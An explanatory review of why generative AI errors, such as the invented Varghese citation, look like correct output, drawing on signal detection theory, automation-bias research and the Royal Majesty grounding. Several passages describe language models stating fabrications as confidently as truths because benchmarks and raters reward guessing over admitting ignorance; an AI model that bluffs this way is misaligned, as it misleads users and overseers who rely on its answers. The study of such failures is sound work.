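# Detecting generative AI errors that look like correct output

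## Announced failures, silent failures and errors that look correct

Monitoring automation means watching a machine do a task for which a person remains responsible. A pilot monitors an autopilot, a driver monitors lane-keeping software, and a lawyer who uses a chatbot to find precedents should monitor the chatbot. Research on monitoring began largely in aviation, spread to medicine and driving, and has mainly studied how well people notice that the machine has gone wrong. Generative AI, software that produces text or code on request, poses a difficulty because its mistakes usually reach the user in the same form as its correct answers, with no alarm or visible malfunction.

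Early on 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected in cruise. In its final report (2012), the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, traced the disconnection to disturbed airspeed readings. A visual warning appeared, the "cavalry charge" alarm sounded, and one of the two co-pilots answered at once, "I have the controls". The crew knew within seconds that they had a problem, but they did not know why the autopilot had disconnected. They never recovered the aircraft, which stalled and fell into the sea with 228 people aboard.

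In early 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a claim by an airline passenger whose knee was hit by a serving cart. Among the authorities the chatbot supplied was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The citation has everything a federal citation should have, in the right order: the parties, the volume and page of the Federal Reporter, the court and the year. The case does not exist, but nothing on the screen indicated this. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records that Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, had read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors, and the false citation had no problems of either kind.

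### Three classes of failure

In an announced failure, the system signals that it has failed, by an alarm, an error message or a disconnection. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Flight guidance system*, requires that when an autopilot disengages each pilot receive a visual and auditory warning "distinct from all other cockpit warnings". An announcement tells the operator that something has failed, but it may not identify what. On flight 447, the false airspeed was far less conspicuous than the disconnection it caused, and according to the BEA no cockpit message identified unreliable airspeed as the problem. Later a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

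A silent failure is one that the system does not signal. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for automated cars that fail without any explicit alert. In the study's driving simulator, the experimenters added a constant error to the car's rate of turn partway round a bend, as might happen if lane-tracking software followed the wrong road marking. The car then drifted towards the edge of the road. The driver got no alert but could see the effects of the failure by comparing the car's position with the road.

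A camouflaged error is a silent failure whose output has the form of correct output, so inspecting the output alone gives little or no sign of the error. The Varghese citation is one example. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes another, from a personal-assistant system. A logging bug put the text of a web error page into the language model's input in place of news items. The model then wrote a confident industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible", based on evidence from one system that Wu also designed and runs. The term is narrower than "camouflaged error" because it covers only cases where an internal fault turns into convincing prose, which excludes the Varghese citation, since ChatGPT produced it without a malfunction.

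### Why detectability is not a property of the output alone

Some readers missed an invented case that others found obvious. LoDuca had the citation but read only for style, and saw nothing wrong. Schwartz at some point looked the case up and could not find it, but he told the court that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Avianca's lawyers also searched, listed seven decisions that they could not locate, and all but told the court that the cases did not exist. When the court ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts, and Castel found the legal analysis in Varghese to be "gibberish". A wrongful-death claim brought by one Varghese turns into another Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight, and the opinion breaks off without a conclusion.

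Readers differed in how much of the fabrication they had in front of them, what they knew about appellate opinions, and which records they consulted. Their beliefs also mattered, because a failed search counts against a citation only if the searcher thinks it could be fake. Schwartz's testimony about what he believed deserves some caution, since Castel found that he had acted in bad faith, partly through conscious avoidance. Because he had reasons not to know, his failure to detect the fakes is weak evidence that he could not have detected them.

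Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when there is only one. All of these answers look equally ordinary. Any reader can check the letter count from the question itself, but checking the birthday requires a record or someone who knows him. Asking again can reveal that the dates disagree, but a user who asks only once won't see this.

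Whether an error is "camouflaged" therefore depends on the output, the observer and the evidence available. A detection rate measured in an experiment reflects the participants and their materials as much as the AI system, so it will not carry over unchanged to a different profession or tool.

### Why a language model's errors come out fluent

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, developers adjust a language model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the text in a very large collection. The model then answers a question by generating text according to the probabilities it has learned, with no separate step for looking up facts. The same process produces both true and false sentences, and gives both the grammar and tone of the training text.

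Errors would arise even if every sentence in the training data were true, as Kalai and colleagues show by tying text generation to a simpler task, that of sorting valid statements from false ones. Any model that assigns probabilities can do this sorting after a fashion: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and an error otherwise. Test the sorter on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and call its rate of mistakes err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Then the share of errors in what the model generates, err, obeys

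err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible in form, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies at the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will generate false ones at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies them.

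A language model's ability to tell correct statements from plausible errors depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for such facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The underlying theorem assumes that facts are random and independent, which is only approximately true of real facts.

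A legal citation combines patterned and arbitrary information. Its format recurs in countless opinions and briefs, but the link between a case name and a particular volume and page is arbitrary. A model is therefore likely to get the format right but make mistakes in matching cases to volumes and pages. These errors look correct because the features a reader can judge at a glance are mostly the patterned ones, which models learn well.

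Kalai and colleagues point out that false answers are avoidable, since a system that gave answers only from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, that is, state a falsehood as fact. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since much depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error.

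The second stage, post-training, removes some errors, such as common misconceptions, and could also teach models to decline to answer, but the way models are graded discourages declining. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. Human ratings can also reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings steer post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged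 ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance.

Models carry some information about their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model's probabilities matched its success rate well. The system may therefore contain a signal of error that is absent from the wording the user sees.

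### Cues that human errors carry

People catch one another's mistakes partly by knowing when to expect them. According to *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge and cluster, so someone who makes one mistake in calculus is likely to make others. People make more errors when tired or distracted, and someone who makes a mistake will often answer "I don't know" to the next question on the topic. Institutions have built checks around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments in hospitals. Schneier and Sanders write that language models make errors at seemingly random times and evenly across subjects, and state them as confidently as they state the truth.

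Their essay contains no measurements, and its claim that errors are spread evenly probably goes too far. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that texts mention often, such as Einstein's birthday, and their theory predicts errors on rarely mentioned ones. Errors therefore cluster according to how often the training text mentions a fact, but no user has read that text. A lawyer can guess that an obscure precedent is riskier than a famous one, but can't tell from this which of six obscure precedents to doubt.

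Schneier and Sanders also emphasize how weird AI mistakes can be, such as advice to put glue on pizza. Almost any reader would catch a mistake like that. Mistakes that are not weird are a greater concern for a monitor. They generally lack the slips of spelling and grammar that might reveal a careless human author. They also lack the pauses of an unsure speaker, unless developers have trained the model to hedge. People can hide these signs too when they bluff, and Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in written exams.

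### Complacency, automation bias and the question they leave open

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, typically when other tasks also need attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical software, describes the risk as highest when the system has generally been reliable, the user is doing several tasks at once, and the shift is nearly over.

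Automation bias has more to do with how users make decisions than with how they monitor the system. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The user relies on the machine's output when they should have looked for information themselves.

Automation bias leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, where they act on its wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment where participants wrote prescriptions using software that was supposed to warn of dangerous ones. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who worked without it. When it raised false alerts, some participants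 acted on them.

In that experiment the human wrote the prescription and the software commented on it, so a missing warning and bad advice were separate events. A chatbot's false answer is bad advice that comes without a warning. Schwartz made a commission error when he relied on Varghese, which the chatbot had given him without a warning.

*Black Box Warning*, a commentary on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, applies the older concept of automation bias and predicts that it will make clinicians overlook a model's fabrications. Its evidence comes from earlier tools, including software that misread electrocardiograms, where clinicians could examine the tracings themselves. Much of the theory was developed for cases like this, in which operators could have noticed the error by looking, so its remedies aim to improve attention, workload and alarms. Silent failures predate generative AI.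 In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its satellite positioning failed without the officers noticing. The newer difficulty is that an observer can examine the output carefully and find nothing wrong. Signal detection theory, which models mathematically how observers tell signal from noise, can at least describe this situation, because it separates the ability to discriminate from the willingness to object. Whether a theory of watching for signals can cover errors that give none depends on how often people can get the missing signal elsewhere, from a source, a test or their own knowledge, and on whether they do.

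## What detection theory says when the output gives no sign of error

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study the limits of the senses, using tasks such as reporting whether a faint tone had sounded. The same mathematics applies to any observer who must sort things into two categories using imperfect evidence. When a person reads AI output, the "signal" is an error and the "noise" is correct output. These terms are awkward here because an error that looks like correct output gives the reader almost no signal in the everyday sense.

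### Sensitivity and criterion

Flagging a fabricated citation is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Flagging a genuine citation is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on the decline in detection during a long watch, explains how the theory accounts for these four outcomes. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence on a single scale, which for a citation might be how odd it looks. Fabricated and genuine citations each have their own spread of values on that scale. The observer picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and flags whatever falls above it.

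Two numbers then describe the observer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide whether to act, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of errors the observer flags, and FA is the share of correct items the observer flags. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A reader who flags half of the fabricated citations and a tenth of the genuine ones has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. The positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag. Both formulas assume the two spreads are bell curves of equal width.

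Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer has no sensitivity if the distributions overlap entirely. Such an observer flags errors and correct items at the same rate, whether the criterion is strict or lax.

A hit rate alone doesn't show whether someone can tell errors from correct output. Someone who flags every citation catches every fabrication, and someone who flags half of them by tossing a coin catches about half. Both have a d′ of zero, because neither is distinguishing fabricated citations from real ones. A study that reports only the share of errors caught therefore leaves open whether its participants recognized the errors or just flagged a lot of output.

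### Two hundred citations

In an invented example, a chatbot supplies 200 citations, 10 of them fabricated, and a reader wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, or 19 of 190. The reader then catches a share Φ(d′ − 1.28) of the fabrications, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a share. If the rate of false flags stays at 10%, the reader catches more fabrications as d′ rises.

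| d′ | Fabrications caught, of 10 | Sound citations flagged, of 190 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 19 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 19 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 19 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 19 | 1 in 3 |

At a d′ of zero, the reader catches one fabrication by luck and would do as well picking 20 citations at random. A d′ of 0.5 might describe a reader with a faint sense that some of the case names sound wrong. The last row represents looking up each citation. Even a search isn't conclusive, because databases have gaps and a genuine case can be hard to find. Schwartz used this reasoning to explain away his own failed search.

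A more suspicious reader catches more fabrications but also flags more sound citations, and how many more depends on d′. To catch five of the ten fabrications at a d′ of zero, the reader has to flag half of everything, including 95 sound citations. At a d′ of 0.5, catching five means flagging about 59 sound citations, and at a d′ of 3, less than one. So greater suspicion is nearly useless against errors that closely resemble correct output, unless the reader is willing to treat much of the correct output as suspect too.

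### Where a reader should draw the line

How suspicious a reader should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates this with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling in the rain is a miss. The commuter wants to avoid both, but one who hates getting wet should drive on doubtful mornings.

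The best criterion follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of items that are wrong. Let M be the cost of missing an error, compared with catching it, and F the cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly accepting the item. Flagging an item pays when the evidence is more typical of errors than of correct items by a factor of at least

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

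For two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. It is higher when errors are rarer and lower when misses do more harm.

In the example of 200 citations, p is 5%. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 19. A reader with a d′ of 3 should then flag about seven of the ten fabrications and one sound citation. A reader with a d′ of 0.5 should flag nothing, because the evidence is never strong enough to outweigh the 19 to 1 odds that a citation is sound. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the reader with a d′ of 3 should flag nearly all the fabrications and about 33 sound citations, but the reader with a d′ of 0.5 should flag practically all 200. As d′ approaches zero, the best policy becomes to flag either every citation or none.

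People may not find the best criterion. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, a paper on memory experiments, describes a model in which people place the criterion badly when they misjudge the base rate, the costs and benefits, or how similar the targets are to the other items. Camouflaged errors make the base rate especially easy to misjudge. A reader with a d′ of 0.5 who looks up every flagged citation in the example will find two fabrications. If the reader learns of no other errors, the chatbot's error rate will seem to be about 1%, when it is 5%.

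### When a check is worth its cost

For most readers, flagging a citation only means deciding to look it up. A false alarm then costs one wasted check, C, and a hit saves the loss the error would have caused, L, minus the cost of the check. With these values, the rule for the criterion reduces to a simpler one: verify an item when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that this item is wrong, given everything the reader knows about it. If the check finds only some errors, the left side is multiplied by the fraction it finds.

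Suppose a lookup costs $20 of a lawyer's time and a fabricated citation in a filing does $1,000 of damage on average. Checking is worth the money when the probability of fabrication is above 2%. If 10 of 200 citations are fabricated, the probability is 5%, so the lawyer should look up every citation, spending $4,000 to avoid $10,000 of damage.

If the text carries no information about which citations are false, all 200 have the same 5% probability, and the lawyer can't save money by checking only the doubtful ones. If the tool improves until only 1% of its citations are fabricated, each check saves $10 on average and costs $20. Checking no longer pays, so the two remaining fabrications go into the filing. This would change if the text carried some information about which citations are false. A reader with a d′ of 1 who flags 10% of the sound citations would flag about 21 in all. Each flagged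 citation would have nearly a 4% chance of being fabricated, so checking those would pay even though checking all 200 would not.

A more accurate tool can therefore lead to more errors reaching the court. At an error rate of 5%, the lawyer checks everything and, if lookups are reliable, files no fabrications, but at 1.9% the lawyer checks nothing and files about four. Skipping the checks can be rational because it leads to $3,800 in damage, while checking would cost $4,000. But part of that damage may fall on a client, an opponent or a judge. A lawyer who expects to bear only 30% of it would check only when the error rate exceeded about 6.7%, and so would skip the checks even at 5%.

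Several things weaken this result. Some errors do more harm than others, so a reader who can't tell which citations are fabricated can still check the ones the argument depends on. Knowledge from outside the text, such as how obscure a case is, also helps. Checking also shows how reliable the tool is. Looking up 20 of the 200 citations at random would cost $400 and give about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten fabrications. Finding one might persuade the lawyer to check the rest. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, which is greatest when errors are well hidden, because the reader then has no other way to learn the error rate.

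The rule also affects who counts as complacent, since p × L > C is one way to determine how much checking a system's failures warrant. By that standard, a reader who skips a check when p × L does not exceed C is not complacent, even if the citation turns out to be false.

### Adding skill and an automated checker

So far this section has treated d′ as a fixed property of the reader. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) break d′ into parts. They consider an organization whose staff review work with help from an automated checker, and ask how well the staff would do without it.

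In their model the reviewers end up with a single summary measurement of each piece of work. It varies around zero if the work is sound and around a higher value, b₀, if the work contains a specified error. The precision of the measurement, the inverse of its variance, is a sum:

I = I₀ + N × K + G

I₀ is the evidence available to people without special training, such as elementary tests. K is human skill, which the reviewers apply over N inspection steps, and G is the precision that the automated checker contributes. The probability of missing the error is then

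m = Φ(a − b₀ × √I)

The number a depends on the false alarm rate the organization tolerates, and is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The term b₀ × √I is d′. The precisions of independent sources add, so the squares of their d′ values add too.

Gan and Gan's numerical case starts with reviewers who have no task-specific training. Their d′ is 0.5, and they catch about 13% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Training and practice add 2.46 to the square of d′, bringing it to 2.71. This raises d′ to 1.645, and the reviewers catch 50.0% of errors. The checker adds another 6.25 to the square, which raises d′ to 2.993 and the share of errors caught to 91.1%. To catch 90% without the checker, the reviewers would need about 3.4 times their current skill.

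Alternatively, they could tolerate more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same staff would catch 78.9% of errors without the checker. This works because their d′ is well above zero. If it were zero, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would raise the detection rate from 5% to 20%, and staff would catch more errors only because they flagged more of everything.

In this model, a source that carries no trace of the error has a precision of zero. A lawyer's experience in judging legal argument may add almost no precision when the error is a fabricated citation, because the citation contains no argument to judge. A database lookup would then have to supply nearly all the precision. If every source has zero precision, the formula gives a miss rate of 95% whatever the reader's skill, the same as flagging 5% of items at random. Gan and Gan say their framework does not establish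 protection against errors "beyond human evaluation".

The sum also requires independent sources. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Counting the second model as a separate source would overstate the evidence. Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation, or asking another chatbot trained on much the same text, has the same problem.

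Their main result is that an organization that weighs costs will pay for less practice and training as its checker improves, because extra skill is worth less while the checker works. They simulate three organizations with checkers of different quality. The one with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The one with the strongest catches 99.3% while it works and 21.5% when it first fails. The gap closes to about six percentage points within ten periods, because the staff know that the checker is down and begin retraining.

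That recovery depends on staff being told that the checker has failed. If it stopped catching errors unannounced, they would have no reason to retrain or become more suspicious, and those in the third organization would go on missing most errors. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker regularly on new cases with known answers, so that a fall in its d′ shows up before anyone declares an outage. They suggest testing people the same way, by planting known errors in otherwise verified work, but warn that such tests measure only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The tests also have to be fairly large. With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is half the d′ of their untrained reviewers.

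The figures come from simulations with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. As empirical evidence that detection weakens, they cite a colonoscopy study in which the share of unaided procedures that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI assistance. They note that the study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. Their result also depends on the false-alarm limit. If that limit is below about 2.3% and the organization's detection is poor, skill and the checker can each make the other more valuable.

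### The case that monitoring theory carries over

On one view, signal detection theory already covers errors that look like correct output, as cases of low d′, so no new theory is needed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to AI, treating the human overseer's job as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) use broader evidence to reach a similar position in *Ironies of Generative AI*. They compare user studies of generative AI, mostly of programmers, with three decades of research on automation in aviation, industrial plants and elsewhere. The title refers to the "ironies of automation", an older idea that the more advanced an automated system is, the more important its human operator may be.

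The main parallel they draw is a shift from producing work to evaluating it. As cockpits became more automated, pilots spent more time supervising the automation, and programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, described the work as proofreading. In one study, programmers using Copilot failed to complete tasks more often than those using conventional autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded. Some said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be because they had not written the code. Experienced air traffic controllers also lost track of the situation when automation made their role more passive.

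A second parallel is the loss of feedback, which bears more directly on errors that look correct. Automation in paper mills moved operators into control rooms, away from the smells and sounds they had used to judge how the plant was running. In some commercial aircraft, a system that automatically adjusted the propeller after an engine shutdown removed the sign pilots had relied on to know that the engine had stopped. Simkute and colleagues see a similar loss when a programmer takes code from an assistant instead of a question-and-answer site, where it would come with competing answers and other people's comments. In detection theory, each of these changes lowers d′ because it leaves the observer with less evidence.

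Simkute and colleagues also describe people who could have noticed a problem but did not look closely. Some programmers skimmed generated code, and others searched it for familiar keywords instead of reading it. The parallel therefore covers both missing evidence and missing attention, which call for different remedies. The paper focuses more on lost productivity than on undetected errors, and the tools in its sources have since changed considerably. A finding that programmers were no faster with Copilot is weak evidence about today's tools. The more lasting part of the argument is that anyone who reviews work they did not produce has less context for judging it.

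Simkute and colleagues also cite a finding that AI coding tools introduce subtle bugs unlike those a human programmer would write. A reviewer's d′ could therefore be lower for the tool's errors than for a colleague's.

### The case that it does not

The older theory of complacency explains missed failures mainly by attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

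On this account, an operator who misses a failure has usually been attending to something else, so the natural advice is to check the automation more often. This helps a pilot who has stopped scanning the altimeter, because the altimeter shows that the altitude is wrong. In signal detection terms, looking at it provides evidence that separates the two distributions, failure and normal operation. Checking more often helps much less with a list of citations that may be false, because someone can read each one carefully five times without getting any evidence that separates the real cases from the nonexistent ones.

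Parasuraman and Manzey compare looking at a problem and still missing it to inattentional blindness, in which a person fails to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. An operator can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. Their account therefore also covers many failures of inspection, but only those where the observer could have noticed something in view.

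That requirement fits some AI errors and not others, and the Varghese case contains both kinds. The citation alone gave a lawyer no visible sign of error, but the plot in the excerpts of the invented opinion changed halfway through. Anyone who read the excerpts and missed that could fairly be described as looking without seeing. The attentional account fits the excerpts well, but it applies to the citation only if "looking" includes going to another source.

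*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes a similar condition part of the definition of automation bias, arguing that a person can be biased towards an automated cue only if evidence against it was accessible. A pilot who follows a mistaken navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. The paper illustrates the first case with a simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

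They then divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. LoDuca, who read the filing only for style, fits the weak form if a legal database counts as readily accessible. Schwartz, who used Varghese after failing to find it, fits the strong form if his account of his beliefs is true.

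Schwartz already had the evidence, so looking more often would not have helped him. He treated it as weak, which in detection theory amounts to requiring more evidence before calling the citation false. Parasuraman and Manzey also allow for this, describing complacency and bias as "conscious or unconscious responses" to too much trust in a system (quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues). The remedy in such a case is to correct the person's belief about how often the system is wrong, but the person can't learn that from a fabrication that no one has exposed.

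It remains unclear how accessible the evidence must be. A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can check one citation in a few minutes, but checking 200 takes much of a week. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, without saying how much work is reasonable. The rule that compares the time and money a check takes with the expected loss gives one possible boundary. Evidence would count as accessible when the expected loss justifies getting it, and a reader who ignored it would then be at fault.

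Attention may also matter differently here than in the older experiments, because Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to competing tasks, and a person reading a chatbot's answer often has none. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as looking for cancer in scans and interpreting electrocardiograms with computer assistance. But a radiologist can look at the scan again, so these findings show that people can neglect evidence even without competing tasks, but they don't show what people do when the output contains no evidence.

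Experimenters could test this disagreement by asking one group of readers to check AI output more carefully and giving another group access to the sources. If readers had been missing errors through inattention, careful reading should raise their hit rate more than their false-alarm rate, so d′ rises. If the output contains no sign of error, careful reading may make readers more suspicious, but hits and false alarms will rise together and d′ will stay near zero, while the group with sources improves. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would have to count the correct answers that readers wrongly rejected as well as the errors they caught.

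## Accident investigations: older automation that failed without warning

Accident investigators have long had to work out whether operators missed a failure through inattention or because nothing in front of them showed it. Errors hidden in normal-looking output predate generative AI. When a cruise ship ran aground in 1995 and an airliner crashed in 2009, automation had failed while its output still looked normal. On Flight 447, by contrast, an alarm alerted the crew at once that the autopilot had disconnected.

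### The Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground at 22:25 the next evening on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers believed they were in the shipping lanes about 17 miles farther east. The grounding injured nobody, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

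The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the roof of the bridge, where the GPS antenna cable had come away from its connector. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the satellite signal first dropped out at 12:52, about 52 minutes after departure, and disappeared completely at about 13:11.

Raytheon, the manufacturer, had designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate ignored wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its route, but the calculated position stayed on the route, and the autopilot steered by it. Averaged over the voyage, the error grew by about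 half a mile an hour.

### The signals and why the officers missed them

The receiver marked the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. Its small screen showed the codes DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution. It changed a flag in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid". It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but nobody had connected an alarm.

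According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping associations, the receiver stood on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the navigation console, where officers were unlikely to hear the chirp. The codes stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, and the officers read that screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a paper chart. They all knew what the codes meant but testified that they had not seen them. The codes were much smaller than the position figures. They had also appeared many times before, during brief losses of signal, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention.

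The flag in the data had no effect because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon expected other equipment to read the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank or unchanging positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to check the flag.

The autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now doing the same calculation from the same compass and speed instruments, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Gan and Gan warn of the same problem when a reviewer and an AI model share a faulty reference. The hourly plots on the paper chart could not reveal the error either, because they used the receiver's positions and so matched the map on the console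 wherever the ship was.

Other instruments could have exposed the error. Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, they would have been about 14 miles apart at 17:00, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

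As the ship approached land, at about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, so the radar check supported the ship's false position by coincidence. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

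The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which the NTSB later traced to Nantucket. Ships in the lanes do not normally see these lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Later the lookouts reported blue and white water dead ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply, and the captain ran to the bridge. He switched on a second radar at a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The radar already in use was set to a 6-mile range. The captain ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

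The NTSB called this a "silent" failure mode because the autopilot sounded no alarm when the receiver changed its source of positions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, adds that the console switched from satellite positions to calculated ones with no perceptible change in its display. The receiver did signal its failure, but weakly and in another part of the bridge from the console where the officers worked. The console map showed the wrong position exactly as it would have shown a correct one, so the officers could not have found the error by studying the map. The NTSB recommended that such systems compare several independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree.

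### A single failure or a growing mismatch

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its probable cause and described the accident as a single-point failure, with no independent component to catch it. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the voyage from the crew's perspective and objected to both descriptions. They argued that the grounding required several factors together. They also thought that calling it a single-point failure hides what is most typical of such accidents, which is that the gap between where people think they are and where the machine has taken them widens for hours without anyone noticing.

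A check could reveal more as the gap grew. Near Bermuda the two navigation systems normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so comparing them in the first hour or two might have shown nothing unusual. By the second afternoon a comparison would have clearly shown the error, but by then the officers had sailed for a day without incident. Each watch took over a position from a trusted colleague, and the captain came to the bridge several times, studied the chart and made no corrections.

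Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that were available from data that people could observe in practice. The warning codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a screen behind a curtain. Officers went there to get a position, so they read the position figures. Even comparing two sets of coordinates takes some effort unless someone plots them both. Past experience also misled the crew. Earlier GPS trouble had made the radar map jump about and had usually set off the position alarm, so a steady map and a quiet alarm seemed to mean that the GPS was working. Lützhöft and Dekker ask why anyone had installed that alarm if officers should not have relied on it.

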